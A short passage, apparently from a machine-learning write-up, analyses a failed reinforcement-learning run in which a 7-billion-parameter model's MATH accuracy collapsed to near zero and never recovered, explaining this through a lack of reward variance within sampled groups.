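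A failed run in Yu and colleagues' experiments illustrates a language model stuck near a bad policy. During training with Clip-Cov, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a MATH test set fell from 60.8 percent at step 3,600 to 0.2 percent at step 4,000, and stayed near zero. Its answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer dropped from 95.2 to 1.0 percent. Most updates around the collapse contained no differences in reward to learn from. If the model's training answers succeeded 0.2 percent of the time, only about 1.6 percent of groups of eight would have contained both a success and a failure. This was a single run, and a mistaken penalty did not start the collapse, but the lack of recovery fits the bandit account.
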